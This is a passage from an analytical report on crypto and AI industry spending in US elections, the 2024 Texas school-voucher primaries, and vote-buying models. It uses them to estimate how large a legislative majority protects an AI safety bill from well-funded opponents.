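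The network became more cautious afterward. Stan reports that it spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, the losing Republican candidate for Senate in South Carolina.

### The Senate races in Illinois and Ohio

Fairshake spent $10.3 million against Juliana Stratton, the lieutenant governor of Illinois, in the Democratic primary for an open US Senate seat. The race resembled the state's open House primaries, but its electorate was about 17 times as large, because Illinois has 17 congressional districts. Stratton won the primary and the general election.

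According to Matt Brown, Fairshake and an affiliate also spent millions supporting Stratton's two main rivals, Representatives Raja Krishnamoorthi and Robin Kelly. Supporting both is an odd way to beat a candidate in a plurality election, because if ads move one of Stratton's voters to Kelly and another to Krishnamoorthi, Stratton loses two votes but each rival gains only one. The failure to beat Stratton may therefore reflect poor strategy as well as the size of the state.

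Ohio was a much larger loss. Sherrod Brown, a Democrat who had represented the state in the Senate for 18 years, lost his seat in 2024, and Fairshake immediately took credit, announcing that he would be leaving "thanks to our efforts". *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that the industry spent $64 million to keep Brown out when he ran in the 2026 special election for JD Vance's old seat, and that he won. Some of that money probably came from outside Fairshake, since White puts crypto spending on three general-election losses, including Ohio, at a total of $58.6 million.

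Sherrod Brown was vulnerable in 2024 mainly because of the state and the year. Trump carried Ohio by about 11 points, while Brown lost by less than 4, so the result didn't show that crypto money could beat a senator by itself. In 2026 the national mood favored Democrats, and Brown won despite the spending.

The ads may still have reduced Brown's margin of victory. Sides and colleagues estimate that television advertising in Senate races costs $200 per vote. At that rate, $64 million would yield 320,000 votes, or nearly 8 percent of the turnout in Ohio's 2022 Senate race. But a Senate candidate in a close race can raise money across the country to respond, which would shrink that effect.

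### Fairshake's record

After the election, a Fairshake spokesman told the newsletter *Crypto In America* that the network had backed winners in 86 of 93 races, or about 92 percent. The network had claimed 91 percent in 2024. White counts almost the same number of wins but divides the races by how competitive they were.

| Type of race | Races | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| Fairshake's candidate was a clear or likely favorite | 74 | 74 |
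| Competitive | 18 | 10 |

White argues that Fairshake spends small sums on candidates who would have won anyway, both to reward loyalty and to raise its win rate. About half of the $154.5 million that Fairshake spent went to losing efforts, which supports her reading.

Fairshake won only one of its four competitive general elections, which implies that it won nine of the other 14 competitive races, presumably primaries and runoffs. White reports that $30.8 million of the $48.5 million crypto groups spent in competitive primaries and runoffs backed winners, which is also just under two-thirds. That record is better than Fairshake's in general elections, as one would expect if money works best without party labels. But a group with no influence would win at least nine of 14 evenly matched races about a fifth of the time, and the three Fairshake-backed candidates who lost competitive general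 elections were all Republicans in a bad year for their party.

The size of the race did not always decide the result. Crypto groups backed the winners of competitive Republican Senate primaries in Alabama and Kentucky. Their only win in a competitive general election was also statewide, in Nebraska, where they spent almost $13.5 million against the independent Dan Osborn.

Combined spending by the crypto and AI industries also had a higher success rate when measured by races than by dollars. In an election-night tally of 88 seats, White's *Election results* found that primary spending had fully met its goal in 80, or 91 percent. Only 72 percent of the dollars were spent on the winning side, so the two industries did worse in the more expensive primaries.

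### Dollars per vote cast

The table below divides outside spending by turnout in an earlier election. For primaries, it uses the 2022 Republican race for governor in Texas, the 2022 Republican race for US Senate in North Carolina, and the contested 2018 Democratic race for governor in Illinois. The House figures assume that each district had an equal share of this statewide turnout. The general-election rows use 2022 turnout.

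| Race | Spending | Votes assumed | Dollars per vote | Did the spender's side win? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Carolina 1st, for Buckhout | $509,000 | 55,000 | $9 | Yes |
| Texas 8th, for Steinmann | $511,000 | 51,000 | $10 | Yes |
| Texas 9th, for Mealer and against Cain | $734,000 | 51,000 | $14 | Yes |
| Texas 10th, for Gober | $747,000 | 51,000 | $15 | Yes |
| Illinois 8th, for Bean | $1.14 million | 78,000 | $15 | Yes |
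| Illinois 2nd, for Jackson | $1.43 million | 78,000 | $18 | No |
| Illinois 7th, against Ford | $2.5 million | 78,000 | $32 | No |
| New York 12th, against Bores | $8.16 million | 90,000 | $91 | Yes |
| New York 12th, for Bores | $19 million | 90,000 | $211 | No |
| Illinois Senate primary, against Stratton | $10.3 million | 1.32 million | $8 | No |
| South Carolina Senate, for Graham | $4.8 million | 1.7 million | $3 | No |
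| Ohio Senate, against Sherrod Brown | $64 million | 4.1 million | $15 | No |
| Nebraska Senate, against Osborn | $13.5 million | 670,000 | $20 | Yes |

These rates are rough. Turnout in California's June primary rose 29 percent between 2022 and 2026, and a similar rise elsewhere would lower most of them by nearly a quarter. The true rates for Gober and Steinmann are probably lower still, because their districts are safely Republican.

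The crypto industry spent about as much per voter in Ohio as Leading the Future did in Gober's district, but 86 times as much in total. A group with $750,000 can therefore advertise as heavily in an open House primary as the country's richest industry networks can in a large state's Senate race.

The table is much weaker evidence that a given amount per voter reliably wins the smaller race. Among the House primaries, the five cheapest efforts succeeded and most of the expensive ones failed. Spending more probably did not cause those failures. The expensive efforts were in harder races, and the Texas and North Carolina candidates may have needed little help.

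Besides being smaller, Gober's race was a Republican primary, and many of its voters may have known little about him before the ads. In Ohio's Senate race, voters could go by party label and had seen Sherrod Brown's name on Senate ballots since 2006, so the same $15 per voter had to change many more opinions that were already settled.

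## Texas in 2024: primaries that changed a majority on school vouchers

A Texas campaign over school vouchers went further than the races described so far and reversed a legislative chamber's vote. In November 2023, the Texas House voted 84 to 63 against vouchers, which let families spend public money on private schools. In the 2024 primaries, Governor Greg Abbott and allied donors tried to unseat the Republicans who had voted with the Democrats, and in April 2025 the House passed vouchers by 86 to 61.

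### The vote Abbott set out to reverse

The Texas House of Representatives' *House Journal* (2023) lists how each member voted on an amendment that removed vouchers from an education bill. All 63 Democrats present and 21 Republicans voted for the amendment, and 63 Republicans voted against it. The speaker did not vote, one Democrat was ill and one of the 150 seats was vacant.

If 11 of those 84 members had voted the other way, vouchers would have survived by 74 to 73. If every seat were filled and every member voted, Abbott would need 76 votes, 13 more than he had.

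Abbott had already tried to persuade the sitting members by vetoing some of their bills and using increases in school funding as a bargaining chip. But 21 of the 24 rural Republicans who had voted against vouchers in April 2023 did so again in November (Bingamon, 2023, *Texas Lege Defeats Abbott's Voucher Plan*).

### From 63 votes to 86

Of the 21 Republican opponents, five retired and 16 ran again in 2024. Nine of the 16 lost their primaries and seven kept their seats. The table compares the 2023 vote with the final vote recorded in the Texas House of Representatives' *House Journal* (2025).

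| Seats | Votes for vouchers in 2025 | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Members had supported vouchers in 2023 | 63 | 63 |
| Vacant in November 2023 | 1 | 64 |
| Opponent retired | 5 | 69 |
| Opponent lost in the March primary | 6 | 75 |
| Opponent lost in the May runoff | 3 | 78 |
| Net gain from Democrats in November 2024 | 2 | 80 |
| Opponent kept the seat and switched | 6 | 86 |

The nine defeats added more votes than anything else, but on their own they would have brought Abbott only to 72. He also needed the five seats left by retirements. Without them, and before any surviving opponent switched, he would have had 75 votes, one short of a majority of the whole House.

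It isn't clear how many of the retirements the governor caused. About 24 percent of the Republicans who had opposed vouchers retired, compared with 6 percent of those who had supported them. A gap that large would arise by chance only about 4 percent of the time, so the prospect of a hard primary may have led some opponents to retire. But some may have opposed vouchers because they already planned to retire and had little to lose by defying the governor.

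### What the seats cost

The attackers spent roughly $20 million, according to published figures. Abbott spent more than $8 million of his campaign funds on the primaries, according to The Texas Tribune's *Texas House runoffs bring wave of GOP incumbent defeats* (2024). AFC Victory Fund, a pro-voucher super PAC, spent almost $4 million in Texas, according to a news report republished by ArcaMax. The conservative group Club for Growth spent $4 million through an affiliate before the March primary and reserved about $4 million in television and radio ads for the runoffs.

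Much of this money came from Jeff Yass, a Pennsylvania investor who gave nearly $12 million to Abbott and AFC Victory Fund and millions more to Club for Growth.

The $20 million is approximate. It includes at least $1.5 million that Abbott spent on open seats and friendly incumbents, and some runoff ads attacking the speaker, Dade Phelan, who had not voted on the voucher amendment. AFC Victory Fund's $4 million may not include the about $2 million it spent on the runoffs.

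Dividing $20 million by the nine defeats gives about $2.2 million per seat. Adding the five retirements lowers the figure to $1.4 million, and adding the six members who switched lowers it to $1 million per changed vote. The lowest figure is right only if the campaign caused every retirement and every switch.

Spending on individual races was closer to the sums in the Illinois House primaries. In the month to February 24, Abbott spent about $4.4 million on ten challengers, an average of $440,000 each, according to The Texas Tribune's *Greg Abbott, Tim Dunn spend millions in Texas GOP primary fights* (2024). Marc LaHood received the most, $672,410, for his race against Steve Allison in San Antonio. Janis Holt received $671,300 for hers against Ernest Bailes, or about $24 for each vote cast in that primary.

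Both incumbents lost even though they raised about as much money as their challengers that month. Allison raised $889,000, about $60,000 more than LaHood, and Bailes raised about $50,000 less than Holt. A political committee funded by Charles Butt, chairman of the grocery chain H-E-B, gave $1.3 million to 11 incumbents' campaigns, half of it to Allison and Bailes. These figures leave out what AFC Victory Fund and Club for Growth spent on their own, so the challengers probably had a real advantage in advertising, but it was far smaller than the 18-to-1 advantage in California's District 67.

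### The margins were too large for advertising alone

Ballotpedia's *Texas House of Representatives elections, 2024 (March 5 Republican primaries)* gives the vote counts. The table lists four of the six voucher opponents who lost in March and the share of voters who would have had to switch from the winner to the incumbent for the incumbent to finish first.

| Incumbent | Votes cast | Incumbent | Winner | Voters who would have had to switch |
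|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travis Clardy | 31,313 | 37.0% | 63.0% | 13% |
| Ernest Bailes | 28,224 | 38.8% | 53.2% | 7% |
| Hugh Shine | 17,164 | 39.5% | 53.1% | 7% |
| Glenn Rogers | 39,869 | 36.6% | 63.4% | 13% |

All four shares are larger than the 4.5-point average effect in Kalla and Broockman's experiments in primaries. Several groups advertising for months could have a bigger effect than one experimental program, but these incumbents probably had other problems too.

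One was the House's 2023 impeachment of Ken Paxton, the state's attorney general, whom the Senate acquitted. Paxton endorsed challengers to members who had voted to impeach him, and the oil billionaire Tim Dunn helped pay for their campaigns. Almost all the Republicans who had opposed vouchers had also voted to impeach. Ballotpedia's figures make it possible to roughly separate the effects of the two votes.

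| Votes in 2023 | Ran again | Lost |
|---|---|---|
| Against vouchers, for impeachment | 15 | 8 |
| Against vouchers, against impeachment | 1 | 1 |
| For vouchers, for impeachment | 40 | 5 |
| For vouchers, against impeachment | 17 | 0 |

Among the Republicans who had voted to impeach Paxton, 12.5 percent of those who supported vouchers lost, compared with 53 percent of those who opposed them. If the 16 opponents had lost at the lower rate, two would have been defeated instead of nine. Abbott would then have had about 73 votes, short of a majority, before any surviving opponent switched. So the campaign over vouchers probably changed the outcome, though anger over the impeachment helped it. The comparison isn't perfect, because most of the opponents represented rural districts and may have been vulnerable for other reasons.

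### Endorsements

Abbott used his endorsement to show Republican primary voters which candidate the leader of their party wanted. According to Ballotpedia, he endorsed ten challengers to voucher opponents in the March primary. Five won outright, three reached runoffs and two lost. Paxton endorsed 35 challengers, of whom seven won, seven reached runoffs and 21 lost.

Abbott backed his endorsements with millions of dollars. Paxton spent nothing on these races in the last month before the primary, though Dunn's group was spending on several of his candidates. The political scientist Mark Jones called Abbott "surgical" in choosing whom to support and Paxton "scattershot", so part of the difference in their records comes from Abbott having picked better races rather than from his spending.

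Incumbents with Governor Abbott's endorsement could still lose. All five voucher supporters who lost their primaries had his endorsement, and all five had voted to impeach Paxton. Reggie Smith, one of the six voucher opponents defeated in March, lost to a challenger whom Paxton had endorsed and Abbott had not.

Donald Trump's name was also influential. Club for Growth said in *Anti-School Freedom 'Republicans' Face Reckoning In Tuesday's Texas Primary* that it was working closely with Trump and Abbott. Texas AFT, a teachers' union that opposes vouchers, found that Trump appeared in the campaign ads more often than vouchers did.

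### Ads about other subjects

Incumbents complained that AFC Victory Fund's mailings were often about border security instead of schools, and one mailing looked like a wanted poster. In the 2025 Texas House debate, James Talarico, a Democrat who opposed vouchers, claimed that none of the ads Abbott had funded were about vouchers. The incumbents' complaint is easier to believe, since both Talarico and the teachers' union wanted to show that voters had not endorsed the policy.

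If most of the ads did concern immigration, the results are weak evidence of whether voters cared how their representative had voted on vouchers. The attackers needed only a message that worked in a Republican primary and members who understood why the money was being spent against them. Clardy knew the reason was his vote against vouchers, telling KERA News (2024), "That's my sin."

### A second round

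Four of the voucher opponents fell short of a majority in March and went to runoffs in May. By then Abbott needed only two more seats, by his own count. Club for Growth spent $4 million on ads in five runoffs, or about $800,000 per race. Butt's committee, which had spent more than $4 million through March 5, largely stayed out of the runoffs. The casino owner Miriam Adelson gave six-figure sums to two of the incumbents in the final weeks. Both lost, as did a third incumbent.

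Runoffs suit outside groups because the groups can move all their money into a few races. In Texas's 2026 congressional runoffs, outside groups paid for 89 percent of the advertising, according to The Texas Tribune (2026).

But a runoff can also save an incumbent. Phelan finished second in March with 43.3 percent, behind a challenger endorsed by both Trump and Paxton. He would have lost his seat under the rules in Illinois or New York, but he won the runoff in May. Gary VanDeaver, the fourth voucher opponent in a runoff, led in March with 45.5 percent and would have won then under those rules. Instead he had to face the same opponent again, and he won.

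### Why six survivors switched

Of the seven opponents who kept their seats, only VanDeaver, who had come close to losing, voted against vouchers in 2025. The other six had also withstood the attack, and three of them, Keith Bell, Ken King and Charlie Geren, had won easily, according to The Texas Tribune's *School voucher supporters bask in primary wins, say goals are within reach* (2024).

Republican members may have feared a second attack in their primaries. Talarico said that before the vote Abbott had called members into his office one by one and threatened to veto their bills and make their primaries "a bloodbath" if they supported Talarico's proposal for a referendum on vouchers. When a Republican member challenged him to say whom Abbott had threatened, Talarico said he didn't have permission to name them. Trump also phoned the Republican members on the morning of the debate and promised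 to support those who voted for vouchers, according to the Texas Observer's *Ending 30 Years of Resistance, Trump and Abbott Break the 'People's House'*.

Another reason is that the six could not have stopped the bill, since vouchers already had about 80 votes without them. Voting no would have angered the governor and the president and achieved nothing, whereas in 2023 their votes had helped to defeat vouchers. The House had also just approved more than $8 billion for public education, which may have made the bill easier for rural members to accept.

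In 2023, pressure on sitting members changed three of 24 votes, but after the primaries, six of the seven remaining opponents changed theirs. An attacker may therefore not have to defeat every opponent. However, Abbott's allies already had a majority before those six switched, so the case doesn't show that a few defeats would have frightened enough members to create one.

### What an AI company could copy

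AI companies could afford to spend $20 million. That is less than half of the $45 million that Meta gave its national committee for state races, and about what Leading the Future had left after the 2026 elections. They can also advertise on whatever subject moves primary voters, as AI super PACs already do in most of their ads. Whether they get a second round depends on the state.

AI companies don't have a governor's standing with primary voters. A company can fund mail that praises a challenger, but few voters would follow an endorsement from Meta or OpenAI, and the company may prefer that voters not notice who paid. A company also can't veto a legislator's other bills. Abbott's campaign could work directly with the challengers, who reported his ads as contributions. Texas bars corporations from giving to candidates, so a company there would have to spend independently or rely on donations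 from its executives.

A company that finds a governor to oppose an AI safety bill will usually not need a campaign like Abbott's, because the governor can veto the bill. Abbott needed the House because he wanted to pass a law, which no governor can do alone. Companies are therefore most likely to need such a campaign where the governor is unwilling to help.

Trump's support is more plausible in Republican primaries, since his AI framework calls on Congress to override some state AI laws. In a Democratic primary, his endorsement would hurt the candidate who received it. An AI company would also need a separate dispute like the one over Paxton, which had already brought challengers and donors into many of the same districts. Meta and Google had such allies in District 67, Airbnb and Chris Larsen, but that was one seat, and Abbott had to gain 13.

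## How many supporters make an attack too expensive

Greg Abbott needed 13 more votes to pass school vouchers, and a $20 million campaign gained him 23. The same campaign would have failed if he had started 30 votes short.

A bill's sponsors can use the same arithmetic to work out how many supporters they need. If a bill needs 51 votes and has 60, its surplus is nine, and an attacker must win over or replace ten supporters to stop it. With a large enough surplus, that costs more than stopping the bill is worth to the attacker. The formal work on this problem is about bribery, which is simpler than an election because a buyer who pays enough gets the vote for certain.

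### Two buyers, with the attacker moving last

Groseclose and Snyder (1996), in *Buying Supermajorities*, argued that buying a larger coalition than needed to win can be cheaper if a rival gets to respond. Most models of vote buying had assumed that a buyer should pay for just enough votes to win. In their model, the first of two buyers, called the defender here, wants the bill to pass and offers money to members who will vote for it. The second, the attacker, sees those offers and makes its own to members who will vote no. The members then vote, with no further offers from either side. The attacker will spend up to W, the amount that defeating the bill is worth to it.

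Suppose a chamber has 101 members who have no opinion about the bill, take the higher offer, and side with the defender in a tie. The bill needs 51 votes. If the defender pays exactly 51 members, the attacker can defeat the bill by outbidding the defender for any one of them. The defender must therefore offer each of the 51 as much as the attacker is willing to spend, W. If W is $1 million, the defender needs $51 million.

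If the defender pays 52 members, the attacker must win over two of them. Offering each member W/2 is now enough, because any two would cost the attacker W. Paying one more member therefore cuts the defender's total by almost half, to $26 million.

With a surplus of k, the attacker must turn k + 1 members. Each supporter needs an offer of W/(k + 1), and the defender's total is

W(51 + k)/(k + 1).

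| Supporters | Surplus | Attacker must turn | Offer to each supporter | Defender's total if W is $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 0 | 1 | $1,000,000 | $51.0 million |
| 52 | 1 | 2 | $500,000 | $26.0 million |
| 56 | 5 | 6 | $166,667 | $9.3 million |
| 61 | 10 | 11 | $90,909 | $5.5 million |
| 76 | 25 | 26 | $38,462 | $2.9 million |
| 101 | 50 | 51 | $19,608 | $2.0 million |

The first ten extra supporters save the defender about $45 million, and the next 40 save less than $4 million.

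Even a defender who pays every legislator must spend almost twice the attacker's limit. *Sequential Legislative Lobbying under Political Certainty* (Le Breton and Zaporozhets, 2008) gives the ratio as 2n/(n + 1) for a chamber with an odd number of members n, which approaches 2 as the chamber grows. A defender who values the bill at less than this multiple of the attacker's limit makes no offers, because it knows it would lose. A defender who values the bill at more makes offers that the attacker can't profitably beat, so the attacker stays out. At most one side spends in this model, and if nobody attacks a bill, the reason may be that its supporters were too expensive to turn.

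### What the members themselves want

If members have no opinions on the bill, the defender should pay all of them. Opposition to the bill limits how many supporters are worth paying for. Suppose each of the 101 members dislikes the bill enough to want $80,000 before voting for it. Each extra supporter still lowers the total offers needed to deter the attacker, but adds $80,000 in compensation. Going from 74 supporters to 75 saves about $83,000 in deterrence, which is more than the added $80,000. Going from 75 to 76 saves only about $77,000, so the defender stops at 75. The defender then pays $9 million in total, of which $6 million compensates members for a vote they dislike.

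In a real legislature, each new recruit would probably be more opposed than the last, since the sponsors would start with the easiest ones.

A bill is cheaper to defend when members already like it. Le Breton and Zaporozhets study a legislature in which everyone prefers the bill, some more strongly than others. The defender may then need to pay only the weakest supporters, or nobody. If all 101 members support the bill and each would want $20,000 to abandon it, the attacker must pay 51 of them a total of $1.02 million to defeat it. An attacker who will spend at most $1 million gives up, and the defender spends nothing. This case most closely resembles an AI safety bill that passes easily because most members favor it.

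Groseclose and Snyder's original paper gave an incorrect condition for bare majorities. Banks (2000), in *Buying Supermajorities in Finite Legislatures*, showed the error with a counterexample. He reworked the model for a finite number of members, where the original had mostly treated the legislature as a continuum, and derived the conditions under which a buyer pays a bare majority or everyone. Groseclose and Snyder (2000), in *Vote Buying, Supermajorities, and Flooded Coalitions*, accepted the counterexample and repaired the result by assuming that the winning buyer leaves at least one member of her coalition unpaid. They added that Banks's work supported their broader claim that bare majorities should be rare. The error doesn't affect the 101-member example, which follows directly from the rules of the game.

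Fehrler and Schneider (2021), in *Buying supermajorities in the lab*, ran what they describe as the first empirical test of the model. Their participants bought supermajorities as it predicts, which is evidence that people can find the strategy when they know the rules and the prices. Sponsors of a real bill don't know what each colleague's vote would cost or how much an attacker is willing to spend.

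### When bidding continues, and when votes stop mattering

The defender has to outspend the attacker two to one only because the attacker moves last. Eddie Dekel, Matthew Jackson and Asher Wolinsky remove that advantage by letting the two sides take turns raising their offers. When budgets are fixed, each side's strength is its budget plus half the value that members attach to voting its way, and the stronger side wins, according to the summary in *Sequential legislative lobbying* (Le Breton, Sudhölter and Zaporozhets, 2012). Suppose the attacker has $10 million and the defender has $6 million, while members attach a value of $12 million to voting for the bill and $2 million to voting against it. The defender wins because its strength is $12 million and the attacker's is $11 million.

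When budgets don't limit what either side spends, the result depends on how much each side values winning and on the preferences of a group of members near the middle. A firmer commitment from one of those members therefore protects a bill much more than another enthusiastic supporter does.

All these models assume that members care about how they vote. If members care only about whether the bill passes, a surplus can offer less protection than it seems to. Le Breton and colleagues show that an attacker can then exploit supporters' expectations about each other. With a surplus of five, the attacker needs six supporters to defect. If it approaches seven and each expects the other six to defect, none of them can save the bill alone, so each may accept a trivial sum. This is the worst case for the defender, though the seven could also refuse if they trusted each other.

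Louis-Sidois and Musolff (2019), in *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying*, find the same effect with a single buyer. In their example, three committee members each dislike a proposal by an amount between 0 and 1 that only that member knows, and the buyer wants to be certain of two votes. Paying only two members costs 1 each, for a total of 2, because each knows the proposal fails without his vote. Publicly offering 8/27 to all three costs less than half as much, because each member is now less likely to cast the deciding vote. In a later version, Louis-Sidois finds that a buyer facing simultaneous votes should pay at least 50 percent more members than the proposal needs.

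This may be part of what happened in Texas in 2025, when six surviving voucher opponents switched after their votes could no longer stop the bill. The recorded surplus can also understate how many votes an attacker would have to overcome. Party leaders often have members who would vote yes if the bill needed them but prefer not to. Leaders release these members once the bill is safe.

### From bribes to elections

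A super PAC cannot legally pay a legislator for a vote, but it can try to replace her. The extension from bribes to elections is this reference's own. Let c be the cost of contesting one seat, p the resulting increase in the chance that an opponent of the bill replaces a supporter, and V the value to the attacker of blocking the bill.

If p is 0.25, the attacker replaces one supporter for every four seats it contests, at an average cost of 4c. In general, each replacement costs c/p. A bill with a surplus of k requires k + 1 replacements, at an average cost of (k + 1)c/p. An attack meant to change the vote therefore stops paying on average when

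k + 1 > pV/c.

For example, suppose a contest costs $1 million, p is 0.25 and blocking the bill is worth $20 million. Then pV/c is 5. If the surplus is four, the attacker needs five seats and breaks even. If the surplus is five, the attacker needs six seats, which cost $24 million on average, so it loses $4 million.

It is easy to overestimate p. If an attack raises an incumbent's chance of losing from 20 percent to 50 percent, p is only 0.3, and that assumes the replacement votes the other way. If half of the winning challengers support the bill, p falls to 0.15. The attack on Alex Bores changed no vote on AI because the winner also supported regulation.

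### Prices from the cases

V is the hardest number to observe, so the table uses three values. The lowest is $20 million, about what the voucher campaign cost. The others are the $65 million that Meta first gave its two state committees and the $140 million that Leading the Future and its affiliates said they had raised. These two favor the attacker, because it would have to put a national budget into one bill in one state to spend that much.

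| Type of contest | Cost per seat | p | Average cost per replacement | Safe surplus if V is $20 million | If V is $65 million | If V is $140 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap and effective | $200,000 | 0.30 | $0.7 million | 30 | 97 | 210 |
| Cheap and weak | $200,000 | 0.05 | $4.0 million | 5 | 16 | 35 |
| Texas vouchers, 2024 | $1.25 million | 0.44 | $2.9 million | 7 | 22 | 49 |
| California's District 67, 2026 | $9.2 million | 0.50 | $18.4 million | 1 | 3 | 7 |

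"Safe surplus" here means the smallest surplus at which an attack loses money on average.

The second row, with a guessed p of 0.05, is closer to the evidence than the first, because Meta spent sums of this size in Illinois and probably decided few races or none. None of the 2026 races supports the first row, which is what people seem to have in mind when they call state legislators cheap to influence.

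The Texas row divides $20 million among the 16 voucher opponents who ran again. Nine of them lost, and about seven of those defeats seem to be due to the voucher campaign rather than the impeachment fight, which gives a probability of 7/16, or 0.44. An AI company without a governor behind it would probably do worse. The 0.5 for District 67 is an assumption, because one race isn't enough to estimate a probability.

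An attacker can also run out of supporters to attack, whatever the value of V. In California's 80-member Assembly, a bill needs 41 votes, so a surplus of 17 means 58 supporters, and an attacker would have to replace 18 of them to defeat the bill. If it contested all 58 seats with a p of 0.3, it would replace 17.4 on average. So even if the first row were right, a surplus of 17 would be enough to survive an average election. If p is 0.05, a surplus of two is enough. To overturn a large majority in one election, an attacker needs contests that usually work, and in the cases so far those have cost more than $1 million each.

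The formula treats all supporters as equally hard to replace, but an attacker would start with the easiest. Suppose a bill has a surplus of three. Four of its supporters would cost $1 million each to replace, and the others would cost $10 million each. The attacker can stop the bill by replacing the first four for $4 million. If the sponsors recruit one more supporter, the attacker must replace five. That would cost $5 million if the new supporter is as vulnerable as the first four, but $14 million if the new supporter has a safe seat. A sponsor who has time to persuade only one more colleague should therefore usually choose one with a safe seat.

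An attacker may also share the cost, as Meta and Google did in District 67. If an AI company's share of the $9.2 million had been $3 million, its break-even surplus at a V of $65 million would be ten instead of three. Cost sharing makes legislators who have also angered other industries more attractive targets. But blocking a bill benefits every AI developer, including those that contribute nothing, so each has a reason to let others pay. Networks such as Leading the Future partly solve that problem by pooling donations.

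### Luck

An attack that contests enough seats to succeed on average can still often fail. Suppose a bill has a surplus of two, so the attacker needs three replacements. If p is 0.3, it has to contest ten seats to win three on average. If the contests are independent, it wins three or more about 62 percent of the time. The other 38 percent of the time, it pays for ten contests and the bill still passes.

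At $1 million per contest, the attack breaks even under the formula when V is $10 million. But $10 million buys only a 62 percent chance of blocking the bill, so V has to be about $16.2 million. Contesting 11 seats, the best choice, lowers that only to $16.0 million. In this example, a surplus of two protects the bill better than the formula implies. A partial success still has some value to the attacker, since one or two friendly new members may be useful on other bills.

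Results in the same election are correlated, because the national mood can help or hurt many candidates at once. Suppose p is 0.5 in a good year for the attacker's candidates and 0.1 in a bad year, and the two are equally likely. The average is still 0.3, but the chance of at least three wins in ten falls from 62 percent to 51 percent, while the chance of at least five doubles from 15 percent to 31 percent. A moderate surplus is therefore less safe than it would be if contests were independent, because the attacker is more likely to win many of them at once.

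Defenders in an election can see which seats the attacker's ads target and send money only to those, an advantage the bribery models don't give them. In Groseclose and Snyder's game, the defender commits money to every supporter before the attacker moves. Suppose an election attacker contests eight seats when a bill has a surplus of four. The attacker must win five, so the defenders can stop it by saving any four. A shared fund can do this without paying for dozens of supporters whom nobody attacks, but it has to exist before the campaign starts because an attacker can hold most of its ads until the last weeks.

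### Two chambers and absent members

In every state except Nebraska, a bill must pass two chambers. An attacker has to win only one of them, so an attack costs only as much as winning the cheaper chamber.

Suppose an AI safety bill has 55 votes in California's Assembly, where it needs 41, and 27 in the Senate, where it needs 21. To block it, an attacker must replace 15 Assembly members or seven senators. If each replacement costs $4 million in the Assembly and twice that in the Senate, where districts have twice as many residents, the Assembly route costs $60 million and the Senate route $56 million. One more Senate vote would raise the cost of blocking the bill to $60 million, because the Assembly route would then be cheaper, while five more Assembly votes would not raise it at all.

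The bribery models have the same asymmetry. Le Breton and Zaporozhets show that when the attacker moves last, a bill's advocate must spend enough in every chamber to deter an attack there. These costs add up, so with two large chambers the advocate needs about four times the attacker's spending limit. When the side that wants to block the bill moves first, it pays only in the chamber where blocking costs least.

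Attackers and sponsors also cannot assume that the second chamber will pass what the first passed. Brown and Garlick (2023), in *Bicameralism Hinges on Legislative Professionalism*, find that the second chamber agrees less often to bills from the first in more professional legislatures, where members have the time and resources to examine them. California and New York both have full-time legislatures, so a large surplus in the Assembly is weak evidence that a bill is safe in the Senate. A bill can also die in committee, even if it has surplus votes on the floor.

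The simple count understates how hard the Senate is to attack, because senators' terms are staggered. Only half of California's 40 senators face election in any one election year, so perhaps 13 or 14 of the bill's 27 supporters would be on the ballot. If p is 0.25, attacking all of them would replace only three or four of the seven the attacker needs to replace, so it would have to keep spending through a second election two years later.

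California, New York and Illinois require a majority of all elected members to pass a bill, so a supporter's absence hurts it as much as a no vote. A bill with 46 supporters in the California Assembly fails if six of them are absent. The Texas House normally counts only the members who vote. A bill ahead by 80 to 70 there fails on a tie if five supporters switch sides or ten stay away. An absence is easier to explain to voters than a reversal, so a nervous supporter can more easily help defeat a bill in states that count all elected members.

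### One governor or many seats

A governor's veto can stop a bill even if it has more votes than it needs in both chambers. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, an earlier AI safety bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

The legislature can override a veto, usually with two-thirds of each chamber, and this limits what a governor's support is worth. Le Breton and Zaporozhets work this out for Congress. An attacker needs 51 senators to stop a bill in the Senate without the president, but only 34, enough to sustain a veto, if the president is on its side. The president's support is therefore worth 17 senators. Myerson and Diermeier (1999), in *Bicameralism and Its Consequences for the Internal Organization of Legislatures*, had also modeled two chambers and a veto, but they ignored overrides as too expensive to matter, which implied that the president's support was worth about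 50 senators.

The same calculation works for states.

| Chamber | Votes withheld to stop a bill without the governor | Votes withheld to sustain a veto | Governor replaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Assembly | 40 of 80 | 27 | 13 members |
| California Senate | 20 of 40 | 14 | 6 members |
| New York Assembly | 75 of 150 | 51 | 24 members |
| New York Senate | 32 of 63 | 22 | 10 members |

These numbers understate a governor's practical value, because legislatures seldom override vetoes. Members of the governor's own party may vote for a bill but refuse to override its veto because that would embarrass the governor. If the legislature won't override, a veto defeats a bill whether it has 41 supporters in the Assembly or 79.

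But electing a friendly governor is expensive. Suppose an attacker could raise its candidate's chance of winning by 10 percentage points for $34 million, the lower estimate of the money behind Matt Mahan. Each friendly governor gained would then cost $340 million on average. The same $340 million would replace about 18 legislators at the District 67 price of $18.4 million each, and more than 100 at the voucher campaign's price. Replacing legislators is therefore the better use of the money unless the bill has a very large surplus or the race for governor is close enough for the money to raise the candidate's chances by more.

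Persuading the sitting governor may cost far less than either. A company can lobby for a veto, or for amendments that make one unnecessary, and the governor may want the company's jobs or its support in the next election. A bill with votes to spare in both chambers may therefore still depend on the governor.

### Retirements and laws already passed

A surplus of supporters shrinks over time because some retire. In 2026, departing members left open nine of the 60 Assembly seats that Democrats were defending. At that rate, a bill with 55 supporters would lose about eight at each election. Their successors haven't committed to the bill, and an attacker can help candidates who oppose it without having to beat an incumbent.

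If its spending raises the chance of an unfriendly successor by 0.3 in each of those eight seats, it gains between two and three votes per election. It would need about six elections, or 12 years, to remove a surplus of 14, but only two or three elections to remove a surplus of four. The sponsors can slow this by winning over new members, some of whom will replace the bill's opponents. Five of the votes that Abbott gained in Texas came from seats where the incumbent retired.

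All this assumes that an election comes before the vote, as it did in Texas. If a sponsor passes a bill before the next election, the attacker has to seek a repeal, which requires a majority in both chambers and the governor's signature. The defenders can block the repeal by holding only one of the three.

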